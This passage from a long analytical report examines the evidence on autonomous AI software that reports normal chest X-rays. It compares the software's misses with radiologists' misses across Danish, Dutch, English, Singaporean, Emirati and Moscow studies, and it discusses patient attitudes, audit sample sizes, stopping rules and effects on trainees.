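| Critical X-rays recognised | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |
| Normal X-rays called normal | 120 of 429 (28.0%) | About 394 of 429 (91.8%) |
| All X-rays called normal | 130 of 1,529 (8.5%) | About 693 of 1,507 (46%) |

Ten of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink auto-reported were abnormal by the panel's strict definition. The critical finding was the pneumonia in the 44-year-old man. According to RSNA, his X-ray showed very faint nodular shadows, mainly in the lower lobes, and slight blurring of the heart's right edge, which happens when the lung beside it fills with fluid. The other nine findings were unremarkable. RSNA shows four of them: a thin strip of collapsed lung in a 58-year-old woman, an extra rib in a 61-year-old, and small bony spurs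 on the spines of two other women.

The original reports had also called those four X-rays and the pneumonia X-ray normal, so for at least five of the ten misses, a radiologist would have given the patient the same wrong answer. Plesner told RSNA that the researchers could not find any X-ray on which the software had made a major mistake. That overstates the software's performance, since their own panel had graded the missed pneumonia as critical.

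### What the gap in sensitivity consists of

The study attracted headlines such as Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Most of the 27 percentage points come from findings that the radiologists probably left out on purpose. Of the 299 abnormal X-rays that their reports called normal, 190 had only unremarkable findings, which these hospitals do not routinely report. A radiologist who saw a spur on the spine and didn't mention it was following local practice, but the study counted the omission as a miss. The researchers acknowledge that they probably underestimated the reports' sensitivity.

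Without the 190, there are 109 misses, of which 39 were critical and 70 were other remarkable findings. The counts are enough to work out roughly what the reports' sensitivity would be if only findings worth reporting counted:

- fewest X-rays with such a finding = 597 critical + 70 others missed = 667
- most X-rays with such a finding = 1,078 − 190 = 888
- sensitivity = between 1 − 109 ÷ 667 and 1 − 109 ÷ 888, or 84% to 88%

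The second Danish study found a consistent result, with radiologists detecting 87.2% of remarkable X-rays. This is weak confirmation because its X-rays came from the same month and the two samples probably overlap. ChestLink missed only one finding worth reporting, so its sensitivity is still at least 12 points higher than the radiologists'.

Some of that gap may be hindsight. The panel could look at scans that did not exist when the radiologist wrote the report, such as the later CT that showed the pneumonia. The software did not have those scans either, but this lowers its measured sensitivity much less. ChestLink leaves most X-rays for a radiologist anyway, and the abnormal ones among them count as detected even if only the CT made the finding obvious. Excluding 22 reports has only a limited effect on the comparison. All 22 were for abnormal X-rays and 20 were for critical ones, but the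 reports' sensitivity for critical X-rays would be 93.7% if the radiologists had recognised all 20 and 90.4% if they had recognised none.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that ChestLink flagged so many X-rays, keeping 1,399 of the 1,529 (91.5%) for a radiologist. A program that flagged 91.5% of the X-rays at random would, on average, have a sensitivity of 91.5% for every disease. That is close to the radiologists' 93.5% for critical findings, which they achieved while calling nearly half of the X-rays normal. ChestLink is clearly much better than random, but its 99.8% sensitivity should be compared with 91.5% as well as with 93.5%.

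Plesner and colleagues call the comparison of accuracy "not meaningful" in their paper, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Radiologists have to balance missed disease against false alarms, while Oxipit tuned the software only to avoid misses. The researchers think a radiologist could probably match the software by flagging X-rays as readily as it does, but nobody would want such reports. The press release is less carefully worded and has Plesner describing the software as more sensitive overall than board-certified radiologists.

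Software that must name diseases can't flag nearly everything, and it compares less well with radiologists. Plesner's group also tested four commercial tools on 2,040 Danish X-rays for collapsed lung, fluid around a lung and filled air spaces. According to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, the tools had sensitivities comparable to the radiologists' but gave more false alarms. When the tools reported a collapsed lung, they were right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the radiologists. In a 31-year-old woman who had been coughing for a month, the radiologist correctly reported a faint shadow beside the heart that all four tools missed.

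Newer software that drafts whole reports leaves things out about as often as radiologists do. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review, cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers judged that something was missing in 18.5% of their ratings of AI drafts and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. Several readers rated the same reports, so these are not error rates per patient.

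### What survives for critical findings

Omitting trivial findings on purpose cannot explain the difference between 39 critical misses and one. An X-ray that ChestLink called normal was also less likely to show something critical than one that a radiologist called normal:

- ChestLink: 1 ÷ 130 = 0.8%
- radiologists' reports: 39 ÷ 693 = 5.6%

With only one miss, ChestLink's true miss rate could be as high as about 4%. Even so, a GP in Copenhagen would probably have had slightly more reason to trust its normal reports than the radiologists', partly because it reported only the easiest X-rays as normal. The radiologists also had to decide about more than 500 others that they called normal and ChestLink did not.

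A fairer comparison uses only the 130 X-rays that the software would have reported instead of a radiologist. The pneumonia was the only critical finding among them, and both the software and the radiologist missed it, so autonomous reporting would have neither added nor prevented a critical miss in this sample. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of autonomous normal reports could still miss a critical finding that a radiologist would have caught, so the sample is too small to be very reassuring.

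ChestLink flagged the other 38 critical X-rays that the radiologists missed. These would have gone back to the same radiologists, and the hospitals' overall sensitivity for critical X-rays would have stayed at 93.5%. The flag probably wouldn't have prompted a much more careful look, because the software flagged nine in ten X-rays, and 78% of those were abnormal, compared with 72% of all the X-rays.

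Radiologists' accuracy may also change once the software removes the easy X-rays, but predictions conflict. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* suggests that long runs of normal X-rays lead people to stop looking too soon, so removing some should help. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists need regular normal cases to stay confident about calling an X-ray normal, and that a list of difficult cases is more tiring. In the Danish sample, the effect would probably be small either way, since removing 130 X-rays raises the abnormal share only from 72% to 78%.

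### Why estimates of radiologists' misses differ so much

Topff and colleagues used Oxipit's software in a way that can correct radiologists' errors, by comparing each finished report with the image. The software found 5,289 disagreements among 25,104 X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. After two rounds of human review, 35 clinically relevant misses by radiologists remained, or 0.14% of the X-rays.

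The 35 serious cases included 25 nodules or masses (13 of them at least 1 cm across), six small lung collapses and four consolidations. The rate of serious cases was 0.1% at the general hospital and 0.3% at the cancer centre. One patient, a 63-year-old with ovarian cancer, had an X-ray that was reported as normal, but a CT scan showed that the cancer had spread to her lung.

Radiologists missed something relevant in 0.14% of X-rays in the Netherlands and overlooked 28% of abnormal X-rays in Denmark. These percentages differ partly because they have different denominators. The next table gives the Danish misses with the same denominator as the Dutch ones. It also includes two studies limited to X-rays with normal reports, one by Kaviani and colleagues in India and the United States, and one by Hwang and colleagues, whose result Topff and colleagues cite.

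| Misses counted | Share of all X-rays | Share of normal reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark, any abnormality | 19.8% | 43% |
| Denmark, critical or other remarkable | 7.2% | 16% |
| Denmark, critical only | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| India and United States, any of nine findings | – | 14.2% |
| Hwang and colleagues, relevant findings | – | 2.4% |
| Netherlands, clinically relevant | 0.14% | At most 0.2% |

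Changing the denominator and counting only critical findings lowers the Danish rate to 2.6%, which is still about 18 times the Dutch rate. The way each study found the misses, shown in the right-hand column, may be one reason. The rates are high where experts read every image and low where researchers relied on software to find the misses, as in the Dutch study and Hwang's.

Findings that both the software and the radiologists missed probably account for only part of this. In Kaviani's study, Qure.ai's software detected about half of the findings that radiologists had missed (69 of 131). If Oxipit's software did equally well on the Dutch X-rays, the true rate would be about 0.3%.

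The definitions of a critical miss probably matter more. In the Dutch study, only seven kinds of finding could trigger a review, and these did not include an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. The miss also had to be one that could change the patient's treatment and worsen the outcome. A nodule that the radiologist had described but wrongly called harmless did not count. "Critical" was a much broader category in Denmark, where the panel applied it to 617 of 1,529 patients. That is four in ten, more than would need a doctor to act at once. In the second Danish study, where one radiologist graded each miss, the reports had critical misses on 14 of 1,961 X-rays, or 0.7%.

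The true rate of misses that would matter to a patient is therefore probably between the Dutch 0.14% and the Danish 2.6%. The 1–3% disagreement rate in everyday practice, mentioned earlier, falls in or near that range. Kaviani and colleagues cite a study of 2,972 X-rays in which software led to a change of care for 1.4% of patients, which is also within the range.

A comparison of software with radiologists is reliable only if the same people looked for both sets of misses in the same way. Otherwise the result can vary widely with the studies chosen. The Oulu study found errors in 0.5% of ChestLink's normal reports after two radiologists had discounted minor findings. The software looks more than 80 times safer if that rate is compared with the 43% for Danish radiologists, but more than twice as dangerous if it is compared with the Dutch 0.2%.

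### Three possible yardsticks

The least demanding standard is that the software should be as good as an ordinary competent reader. Nash and colleagues propose a similar one, that autonomous software should be non-inferior to British reporting standards, meaning no worse by more than a margin agreed in advance. They cite the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for the education, training and preceptorship of reporting practitioners* (2023). A trainee reporter must score 90% on a test of 100 chest X-rays, about 30 normal and 70 abnormal. A supervisor then double-reports at least 400 consecutive X-rays from the new reporter, who must also report 90% of these correctly.

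That test works well for a person who has to report everything, but poorly for software that only issues normal reports. Here is how two programs would score if judged only on whether they separate normal from abnormal X-rays.

| | Normal X-rays right (of 30) | Abnormal X-rays right (of 70) | Mark | Wrong normal reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChestLink, at its Danish accuracy | 8 | 69 | 78%, fail | About 1 in 9 |
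| A program that misses ten abnormal X-rays | 30 | 60 | 90%, pass | 10 in 40 |

(ChestLink's figures are rounded, but its mark is not based on the rounded ones.)

The program that passes is far more dangerous, because a quarter of its normal reports are wrong. A non-inferiority test based on sensitivity alone has the opposite fault. If the margin is three percentage points below the Danish radiologists' 93.5%, the program that keeps a random 91.5% of X-rays for a radiologist would pass in a large enough trial. The College's document could be more useful as a checklist. Its appendix lists the diseases a reporter should be able to recognise, from tuberculosis and septic emboli to misplaced pacemaker leads, and a vendor could report the software's sensitivity for each.

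In HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest X-ray*, Plesner argues that the software needs to be more sensitive than a radiologist, because at equal sensitivity its misses were more often critical. This standard takes the severity of misses into account, but it still compares the software with a radiologist across all X-rays, when the software will replace radiologists on only some of them.

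The strictest position would require the software to be no worse than radiologists on any disease. A good argument for this rule is that different radiologists overlook different things, but every copy of a program has the same blind spot, so one particular disease could be missed at every hospital that uses the program. Two of the women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish study, thought that a radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited harm, while a systematic error by software could be catastrophic. However, the rule is unworkable as a condition of approval, because showing that software meets it for even one rare disease can take hundreds of thousands of X-rays. It could reasonably apply to a short list of common and dangerous findings, such as lung masses and collapsed lungs.

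People seem to want software to make fewer mistakes than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Danish hospital where software for grading arthritis in knee X-rays misclassified its first patient. Lenskjold and colleagues asked the radiology department's staff, including secretaries, what error rate would be acceptable. The 44 people whose answers they used would accept an average of 11.3% from human reporters and 6.8% from software. The software's measured error rate was 13%, about twice what the staff would accept from it, while human readers' error rate of 10–14% was roughly what they would accept from people. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that software need not always have a lower error rate than people if it keeps to a reasonable standard and helps a department that is short of staff,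 a conclusion that is easier to accept for knee arthritis than for lung cancer.

For chest X-rays, the most useful measure is the number of serious findings, per autonomous normal report, that the software would miss and radiologists would have caught. In the first Danish study, there were none in 130 reports. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, there were 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400, all of which appeared in the written reports. The trial could detect only misses that a written report had mentioned, so it could not count all the software's errors, but it was well suited to counting those that radiologists would have avoided.

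Any software will probably make some extra serious misses in a large enough sample. Even if it is better than a radiologist on average, a hospital has to decide whether quicker reports and more time for difficult X-rays justify one extra serious miss in 400.

The answer could be different where no radiologist would have read the X-ray promptly, or at all. In a study cited by Kaviani and colleagues, radiologists found an abnormality in 12.5% of the X-rays that other physicians had read as normal. If the referring doctor would otherwise read the X-ray alone, software could benefit patients even if it performs worse than a radiologist.

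### The 5% who endorse autonomous AI

The 5% support for autonomous AI mentioned earlier comes from the Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). Nash and colleagues cite a 2023 article for the figure, but that article is older than the survey. The polling company J.L. Partners asked 1,021 adults in Great Britain in December 2024 which of these statements was closest to their view.

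| Statement, shortened | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist examines the scan, with AI as a tool | 39% |
| AI works independently, and a doctor checks its results afterwards | 36% |
| Doctors examine scans without AI | 13% |
| AI works independently and detects illness without radiologists' input | 5% |
| Don't know | 7% |

People could choose only one statement, so 5% is the share who prefer full autonomy, and more may be willing to accept it. The full-autonomy statement also describes software that detects illness in every kind of scan, which goes much further than reporting the most obviously normal chest X-rays. More than a third chose independent AI with a later check by a doctor, which could include software that releases a normal report before anyone has looked at the image.

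Patients who were having a chest X-ray gave a very similar answer. Kyeremeh, Anderson and colleagues, in *Patient Views on the Use of AI for Chest X-Ray Assessment*, surveyed 175 people at an Aberdeen hospital in 2022. When asked how software should be used, 92.6% said as an aid to a doctor, 4.9% said alone and 2.5% said not at all. Only two people objected to AI in their care, so the resistance is specifically to leaving out the doctor. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, a 2026 survey of 162 outpatients, 64% likewise thought healthcare should use AI, but there was strong opposition to letting it decide alone.

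Patients are more likely to say they would accept AI than that they would prefer it. In an Irish survey of 1,041 radiology patients, which Silverberg describes in RSNA's conference newspaper for 2025, just 20.4% would accept AI as the only reader even if it was quicker or more accurate. That is four times the British figure, but most patients would still turn down a more accurate reading because no radiologist was involved. More than half (54%) wanted to give written consent before AI interpreted their images.

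These attitudes could greatly reduce the workload saving, depending on how the law treats consent. Suppose the software could auto-report 20% of a hospital's X-rays. In Aberdeen, a quarter of patients wanted to be able to opt out. If the same proportion of the hospital's patients did so, and their X-rays were typical, the share would fall to 15%. If the hospital needed explicit consent and only the 20.4% in the Irish survey gave it, the share would be about 4%.

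## Running the system in live use and auditing it

Software has labelled chest X-rays as normal during routine work in England, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Moscow, but in the published studies radiologists read those X-rays too. The studies therefore give little evidence of what happens when nobody checks the software's results. A hospital that stops reading auto-reported X-rays has to search deliberately for missed abnormalities, and a reliable search can take up much of the time saved.

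### The red dot deployment in two NHS trusts

Red dot went live in Somerset in December 2022 and in Calderdale and Huddersfield in March 2023, for X-rays that GPs had requested. Smith and colleagues analysed the 4,654 X-rays it processed from 1 April to 13 May 2023. It labelled 930 of them high-confidence normal. The company had adjusted the thresholds after the period ended so that this label covered 20% of X-rays at each trust. One of three radiologists reread each labelled X-ray. They found 36 errors (3.9%), 16 in Somerset and 20 at the other trust, and judged none of them clinically significant.

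Red dot issued its reports without a radiologist, but radiologists audited the same images. They finished 99.3% of the audits within 24 hours of the X-ray's arrival, and the average was 3 hours 50 minutes. The trusts' own staff therefore had fewer X-rays to report, but the reading had moved to other radiologists. Smith and colleagues call the audit an important way to find the software's errors, and conclude that hospitals should combine AI with radiologists.

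Finding no significant miss in 930 X-rays is also weak evidence. By the rule of three, the true rate of significant misses could be as high as one in 310. The software in the silent trial by Storey and colleagues missed significant findings in about one in 400 auto-reported X-rays. If red dot had missed them at the same rate, a sample of 930 would still have shown none about 10% of the time. One radiologist did 84% of the audits, with no second opinion, so the result depends heavily on that person's judgement.

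Some of the 36 errors also seem less trivial than the auditors judged them to be. One was a windpipe displaced to one side, which can be harmless but can also mean that a mass is pushing it. Another was a partial collapse of the lung, which the auditors presumably thought too small to matter, although "collapse" comes first on the company's own list of possibly significant findings.

If red dot had labelled fewer than 20% of the X-rays at one trust in live use, raising the threshold to reach 20% would have added X-rays from outside the live audit. Smith and colleagues don't give the share it labelled at each trust in live use, so it is unclear whether this happened.

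Neither trust appears to have published a later audit. Red dot is no longer on the UK market, and there seems to be no public account of how the service in the two trusts ended.

### Singapore and the Emirates

The other three studies are much larger. The table's counts for Singapore and the Emirates come from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, which does not divide their misses by severity.

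| | England | Singapore | Emirates | Moscow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | GP | Emergency | Visa applicants | Screening |
| X-rays | 4,654 | 20,944 | 1,309,443 | 575,549 |
| Labelled normal | 930 (20.0%) | 5,989 (28.6%) | 936,252 (71.5%) | 315,491 (54.8%) |
| Misses | 36 | 299 | 749 | 411 |
| Normal labels that were wrong | 3.9% | 5.0% | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Reference standard | One auditor | Radiologists' reports | Radiologists' reports | Expert review |

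Sridharan, Seah and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World evaluation of an AI triaging system for chest X-rays*, studied Lunit's triage software at a Singapore hospital. The software sorted X-rays into normal, non-urgent and urgent. Between August and December 2023, 43 radiologists approved reports on all 20,944 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well triaging lung x-rays in real-world settings*. Judged against the radiologists' reports, one in 20 of the software's normal labels was wrong. That error rate might be tolerable for ordering a worklist, which was the software's job, but would be poor for final reports on emergency patients. The 2026 review rated the study's risk of bias as high, partly because the study may not have judged all the X-rays by the same standard.

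The Emirates study (AlJasmi and colleagues, 2024) retrospectively assessed Qure.ai's qXR after visa screening centres had begun using it. Only about one in 1,250 of the software's normal labels was wrong. The error rate was this low mostly because only 1.5% of applicants had an abnormal X-ray, so labelling X-rays as normal at random would have been wrong just one time in 67. The software missed 749 of 19,632 abnormal X-rays, or about one in 26, a sensitivity of 96.2%.

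Radiologists' reports are a doubtful standard for judging software that is already in use. If radiologists can see a "normal" label before reading the X-ray, it may influence their reports, and an abnormality that both they and the software missed would count as agreement. A live study can avoid this influence by hiding the label until the radiologist has finished the report.

No published prospective study of ChestLink appears to count missed abnormalities. The best prospective evidence from 2025 and 2026 is the silent trial by Storey and colleagues.

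### How Moscow's specificity came out at 100%

Between May and September 2024, a team led by Vasilev ran three Russian programs, set for maximum sensitivity, on 575,549 preventive examinations (*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, 2025). The examinations included ordinary chest X-rays and fluorograms, a type of chest X-ray common in Russian mass screening. The programs labelled 54.8% of the examinations normal and, by the team's figures, made clinically significant errors on 0.05%.

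A subtraction explains the 100% specificity that the 2026 review lists for this study, along with 260,058 true positives:

575,549 examinations − 315,491 labelled normal = 260,058

The reviewers counted an X-ray as abnormal whenever a program kept it for a radiologist. By that rule, even a program that picked X-rays at random would have a specificity of 100%.

A more realistic figure needs an estimate of how many people really had an abnormal X-ray. Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues, in *Frequency of abnormal findings on chest radiographs*, found abnormalities in 16.7% of chest X-rays from mass screening. Applied to the Moscow study:

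- abnormal X-rays = 575,549 × 16.7% ≈ 96,100
- normal X-rays ≈ 479,400
- normal X-rays auto-reported = 315,491 − 411 = 315,080
- specificity ≈ 315,080 ÷ 479,400 = 66%

The true value could be higher, because the programs were also meant to keep X-rays with harmless age-related changes, and the 16.7% may not include these. But the review cites an earlier Moscow test in which software set to 100% sensitivity had a specificity of 77.4%. The auto-reported share of 54.8% is unaffected because it comes from a simple count.

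Of the 315,491 X-rays labelled normal, 290 (about one in 1,090) had a clinically significant abnormality that was missed. Experts found these in a staged review. Unless they carefully reread every image, the real number is higher.

### What the Moscow programs missed

In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy, 2025), two radiologists reviewed all 411 misses using the patients' records and earlier scans. Most of the significant misses (188 of 290) were consolidations or similar shadows, usually low in the lungs. Another 78 were nodules or other small focal shadows, and 12 of these were more than 10 mm across.

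Some of the missed abnormalities were large. The software labelled one X-ray normal although it showed a shadow 103 mm across. The patient was a 28-year-old man with a fever, a productive cough and crackles in his right lung.

Of the 188 patients with missed consolidations, 161 had signs of an acute chest infection in their records. Another 19 were having follow-up X-rays for a known consolidation. In nine of those 19, the software had marked the first X-ray correctly and then labelled the later one normal. One patient, who should not have been in a screening programme, had a shadow that shrank from 124 mm to 61 mm in nine days. He was recovering, but his chest was still far from normal.

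Keeping both groups out of autonomous reporting could have prevented up to 180 of the 290 significant misses. This safeguard would be simple, since it needs only an eligibility rule and staff who follow it. But many people with healthy lungs also have a recorded cough, so the rule would return some normal X-rays to radiologists. The study doesn't show how many, because the researchers searched only the records of patients whose disease the software had missed.

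### Running two programs on each X-ray

The Moscow group has proposed having two programs check every X-ray, with the software reporting it as normal only if both agree. The 2026 review, which shares authors with the Moscow studies, predicts that this would "completely mitigate clinically significant errors" and reduce cost savings only from 43.7% to 40.4%.

The group then tested the idea in *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), giving each of the 411 missed X-rays to a program other than the one that had missed it.

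| Missed finding | Missed by the first program | Caught by the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidation or similar shadow | 188 | 51 (27%) |
| Nodule or other focal shadow | 78 | 11 (14%) |
| Other clinically significant finding | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Clinically insignificant finding | 121 | 56 (46%) |
| Total | 411 | 130 (32%) |

The second program failed to catch 216 of the 290 significant misses. It did worst on nodules, where a miss could leave a cancer untreated, and much better on findings such as healed fractures. Results also varied widely by program. One caught 130 of the 358 misses it received from the other two, while another caught none of the 53 it received.

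(The paper says the miss rate fell from 0.071% of examinations to 0.052%, which corresponds to 112 fewer misses. With the 130 in its results, the rate would be 0.049%.)

The appeal of a second program rests on multiplying two small numbers:

share of disease that both miss = share the first misses × chance that the second misses it too

In Moscow, the second program missed 68% of what the first had missed. At that rate, adding a second program to one that misses 1% of abnormal X-rays would lower the share missed only to 0.68%. If each program missed 1% and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.01%.

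The two programs' errors coincide because both analyse the same image. A faint nodule behind a rib is hard for both to detect, and neither receives the patient's history or earlier X-rays. Programs from different companies may also have been trained on similar collections of X-rays, labelled by radiologists who overlook similar abnormalities.

Bazhin and colleagues estimate that adding a second program could reduce the number of auto-reported X-rays by 15–20%. That is a large reduction for catching 26% of the significant misses, since sending a random 20% of the X-rays back to radiologists would catch about 20% of them. Lowering the threshold of a single program may catch more misses for a similar reduction. In the second Danish study, raising sensitivity from 98.0% to 99.0% reduced the auto-reported share by 13% and halved the misses. The comparison is rough because the software and patients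 were different. A second program might still catch a disease that the first always scores near zero. Before buying two programs, a hospital should test each on the other's known misses.

### How large an audit has to be

If a hospital auto-reports 29,000 X-rays a year, a fifth of its total, and 0.15% of them show a significant finding, as in the Midlands evaluation, the system would make about 44 significant misses a year. That is less than one a week, spread over many GPs and wards. A GP who came across one might reasonably put it down to bad luck, and nobody would see all 44. Nash and colleagues warn against relying on incident reports, because staff report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

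The alternative is for radiologists to read a random sample, but the sample may contain no significant misses. At a miss rate of 0.15%, a sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance (0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none, even though the software would be missing 44 significant findings a year.

| True rate of significant misses | None in 1,000 | None in 2,000 | None in 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 61% | 37% | 8% |
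| 0.15% | 22% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.30% | 5% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

An auditor who finds a sample of 1,000 clean therefore can't tell a good system from one that misses three times as many significant findings. These figures also assume that the auditor notices every significant finding. If the auditor notices only half, which is quite possible for faint shadows, a sample of 1,000 would appear clean 47% of the time at the 0.15% rate.

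The department can keep auditors alert by mixing the sample, unmarked, into the ordinary worklist. It can also add a few old X-rays with known misses and count how many the auditors catch, to estimate directly how much the audit overlooks.

### Introducing the software in stages

According to RSNA, Plesner's group wants the next ChestLink studies to be larger and prospective, with radiologists still reviewing the X-rays it reports. Dubinsky (2024) reports in *Study finds that AI tool can help rule out abnormal pathology* that Plesner expects the Annalise tool to sort the worklist at first and report automatically only after a pilot has produced data on missed findings. A hospital could take the same approach in four steps.

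| Step | Who reads the X-rays labelled normal | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | Radiologists, as before | Licence, installation and checking disagreements |
| Full double reading | A radiologist reads every one | All the reading time, and recalling patients after an error |
| Sampled audit | Radiologists read a random sample | A share of the time saved |
| Linkage to later scans and cancer records | A panel reads those of patients who turn out to be ill | Access to data, panel time and a long delay |

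**Silent running** puts no patient at risk and needs no change in the law. The main choice is how long to continue. At the hospital with 29,000 auto-reported X-rays a year, three months would yield about 7,250 normal labels. If one in 400 were a significant miss, there would be about 18 misses, enough to show what kinds of disease the software overlooks. A full year, as in the trial by Storey and colleagues, would also cover the winter peak in pneumonia. Checking disagreements takes time, and in that trial more than half of them were errors by the language software. The hospital should also have someone reread some of the X-rays that both the software and the radiologist called normal, because checking disagreements can't reveal abnormalities that both missed.

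Silent running can't show how people behave once they see the results. Resaro's *Evaluating the use of AI in the deployment setting*, about software for public clinics in Singapore, argues for testing how a tool fits into existing work as well as how accurate it is.

In **full double reading**, a radiologist reads each X-ray, either before the normal report goes out or soon afterwards, as in the red dot audit. Checking first is safer but delays the patient's result. If the check comes afterwards, the hospital needs a dependable way to reach a patient whose report was wrong.

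Having a radiologist report normal X-rays may take less time than hospitals expect. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, and again at least four weeks later with findings from Lunit's software and a tool that drafted the report. For normal X-rays, the median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds. At those speeds, 29,000 normal X-rays a year would take 967 hours unaided and 97 hours with the software, so removing the radiologist completely would save only another 97 hours.

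The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether a 12-second look protects the patient. The radiologists deleted at least one of the software's findings in 47% of all the X-rays but added one it had not flagged in only 3%. They may have had little to add, or they may have been relying on the software's findings to decide where to look. A hospital should find out which before it treats a quick check as a safeguard, and the planted X-rays described above would be a simple way to do so.

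**Sampled audit** is the first step at which some patients' X-rays go unread. A sample of 2,000 every three months means 8,000 readings a year. For the hospital with 29,000 auto-reported X-rays, that would use up 28% of the time saved, or 55% if a careful search takes twice as long as an ordinary reading. Smaller hospitals can't audit on this scale alone. The two red dot trusts together would have had about 8,000 auto-reported X-rays a year, so the same audit would mean reading all of them. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their results with others that use the same version of the software, preferably through a national scheme. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) calls infrastructure, expertise and funding essential for this kind of monitoring.

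Every month, a computer could link autonomous normal reports to later records and list the patients who went on to have an abnormal chest CT or a cancer diagnosis. On the rough estimate from the LungIMPACT trial, about one in 500 patients with an autonomous normal report would have lung cancer, or 58 of the 29,000. A panel could review those 58 patients' X-rays in a few days, mixed with X-rays of healthy patients to limit hindsight bias. Linkage can find tumours that an ordinary auditor would overlook, but it is slow. In LungIMPACT, cancers that neither the software nor the radiologist flagged took a median of 177 days to diagnose. The hospital should therefore set up the linkage during silent running, so that the first results arrive before anyone decides that radiologists can stop reading these X-rays.

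### Stopping rules

A hospital should decide in advance what results would make it switch the software off, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results once it depends on the time saved. For example, if it accepts significant misses in 0.15% of X-rays and audits 2,000 a quarter, it would expect three misses each quarter and could pause autonomous reporting if it found seven or more.

| True rate | Expected misses in 2,000 | Chance of seven or more |
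| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% (acceptable) | 3 | 3% |
| 0.30% | 6 | 39% |
| 0.45% | 9 | 79% |

The rule would cause a false alarm about once in 30 quarters. It would usually catch a tripling of the miss rate within one quarter, but a doubling could easily go unnoticed for two or three quarters. Pausing after five misses would catch a doubling sooner but would cause a false alarm in nearly one quarter in five.

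Nash and colleagues list changes that can make software less accurate over time, including new patients, new X-ray machines and new reporting standards. Tracking the share of X-rays reported automatically gives early warning of many such changes and requires no extra work. With about 2,800 X-rays a week and a usual share of 20%, chance alone would keep the weekly figure between 18.5% and 21.5% about 95% of the time. A sudden move to 26% would justify returning to full double reading until someone had found the cause. A software update would also justify returning to full double reading. A steady share is less reassuring, since the software could miss every case of a rare disease without visibly changing the share.

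Bazhin and colleagues want contracts to let hospitals suspend a program whose quality drops sharply and to impose financial penalties on the vendor. They also want hospitals to be able to replace the program without interrupting the service. The hospital also needs enough radiologists to take over the program's work. In the example above, suspending it would return about 560 X-rays a week to the worklist, and a department that had left posts unfilled because of the software might be unable to stop using it. The hospital would also have to decide how far back to reread X-rays. If the last satisfactory audit was three months ago, about 7,250 may need rereading.

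### Effects on radiologists and trainees

The software would still leave radiologists with many normal X-rays, as it did in the Danish sample. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, 57% of the X-rays left for radiologists were abnormal, compared with about 47% of all the X-rays. In the Emirates, only 5% of the X-rays that qXR left for radiologists were abnormal.

Autonomous reporting removes the plainly normal X-rays from a radiologist's workload. The normal ones that remain are those the software flags as suspicious, perhaps because of an old scar, a shallow breath or the patient's age. A radiologist who sees few plainly normal X-rays could gradually become more likely to call a borderline one abnormal, which would lead to more unnecessary CT scans. None of the live studies followed radiologists long enough to test this. A department could watch for it by tracking how often each radiologist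 recommends a CT scan after a chest X-ray.

Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, mixed worklists and a random allocation of normal X-rays to radiologists. The audit sample could serve as that random allocation, so radiologists would check the software and stay familiar with normal chests through the same readings. If 8,000 audit X-rays a year were added to the 116,000 that the software leaves for radiologists, about one in 16 X-rays on a radiologist's list would come from the audit.

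Trainees may lose more, since they are still learning how much healthy chests vary. Nash and colleagues point out that some radiologists find it harder to recognise a normal X-ray than to spot disease. They propose giving trainees teaching lists of normal cases, or having them report X-rays that the software has already called normal. The second option would give trainees practice and add some checking for little extra work. It should not replace the audit by experienced radiologists, because the most important missed abnormalities are often faint enough for a trainee to overlook.
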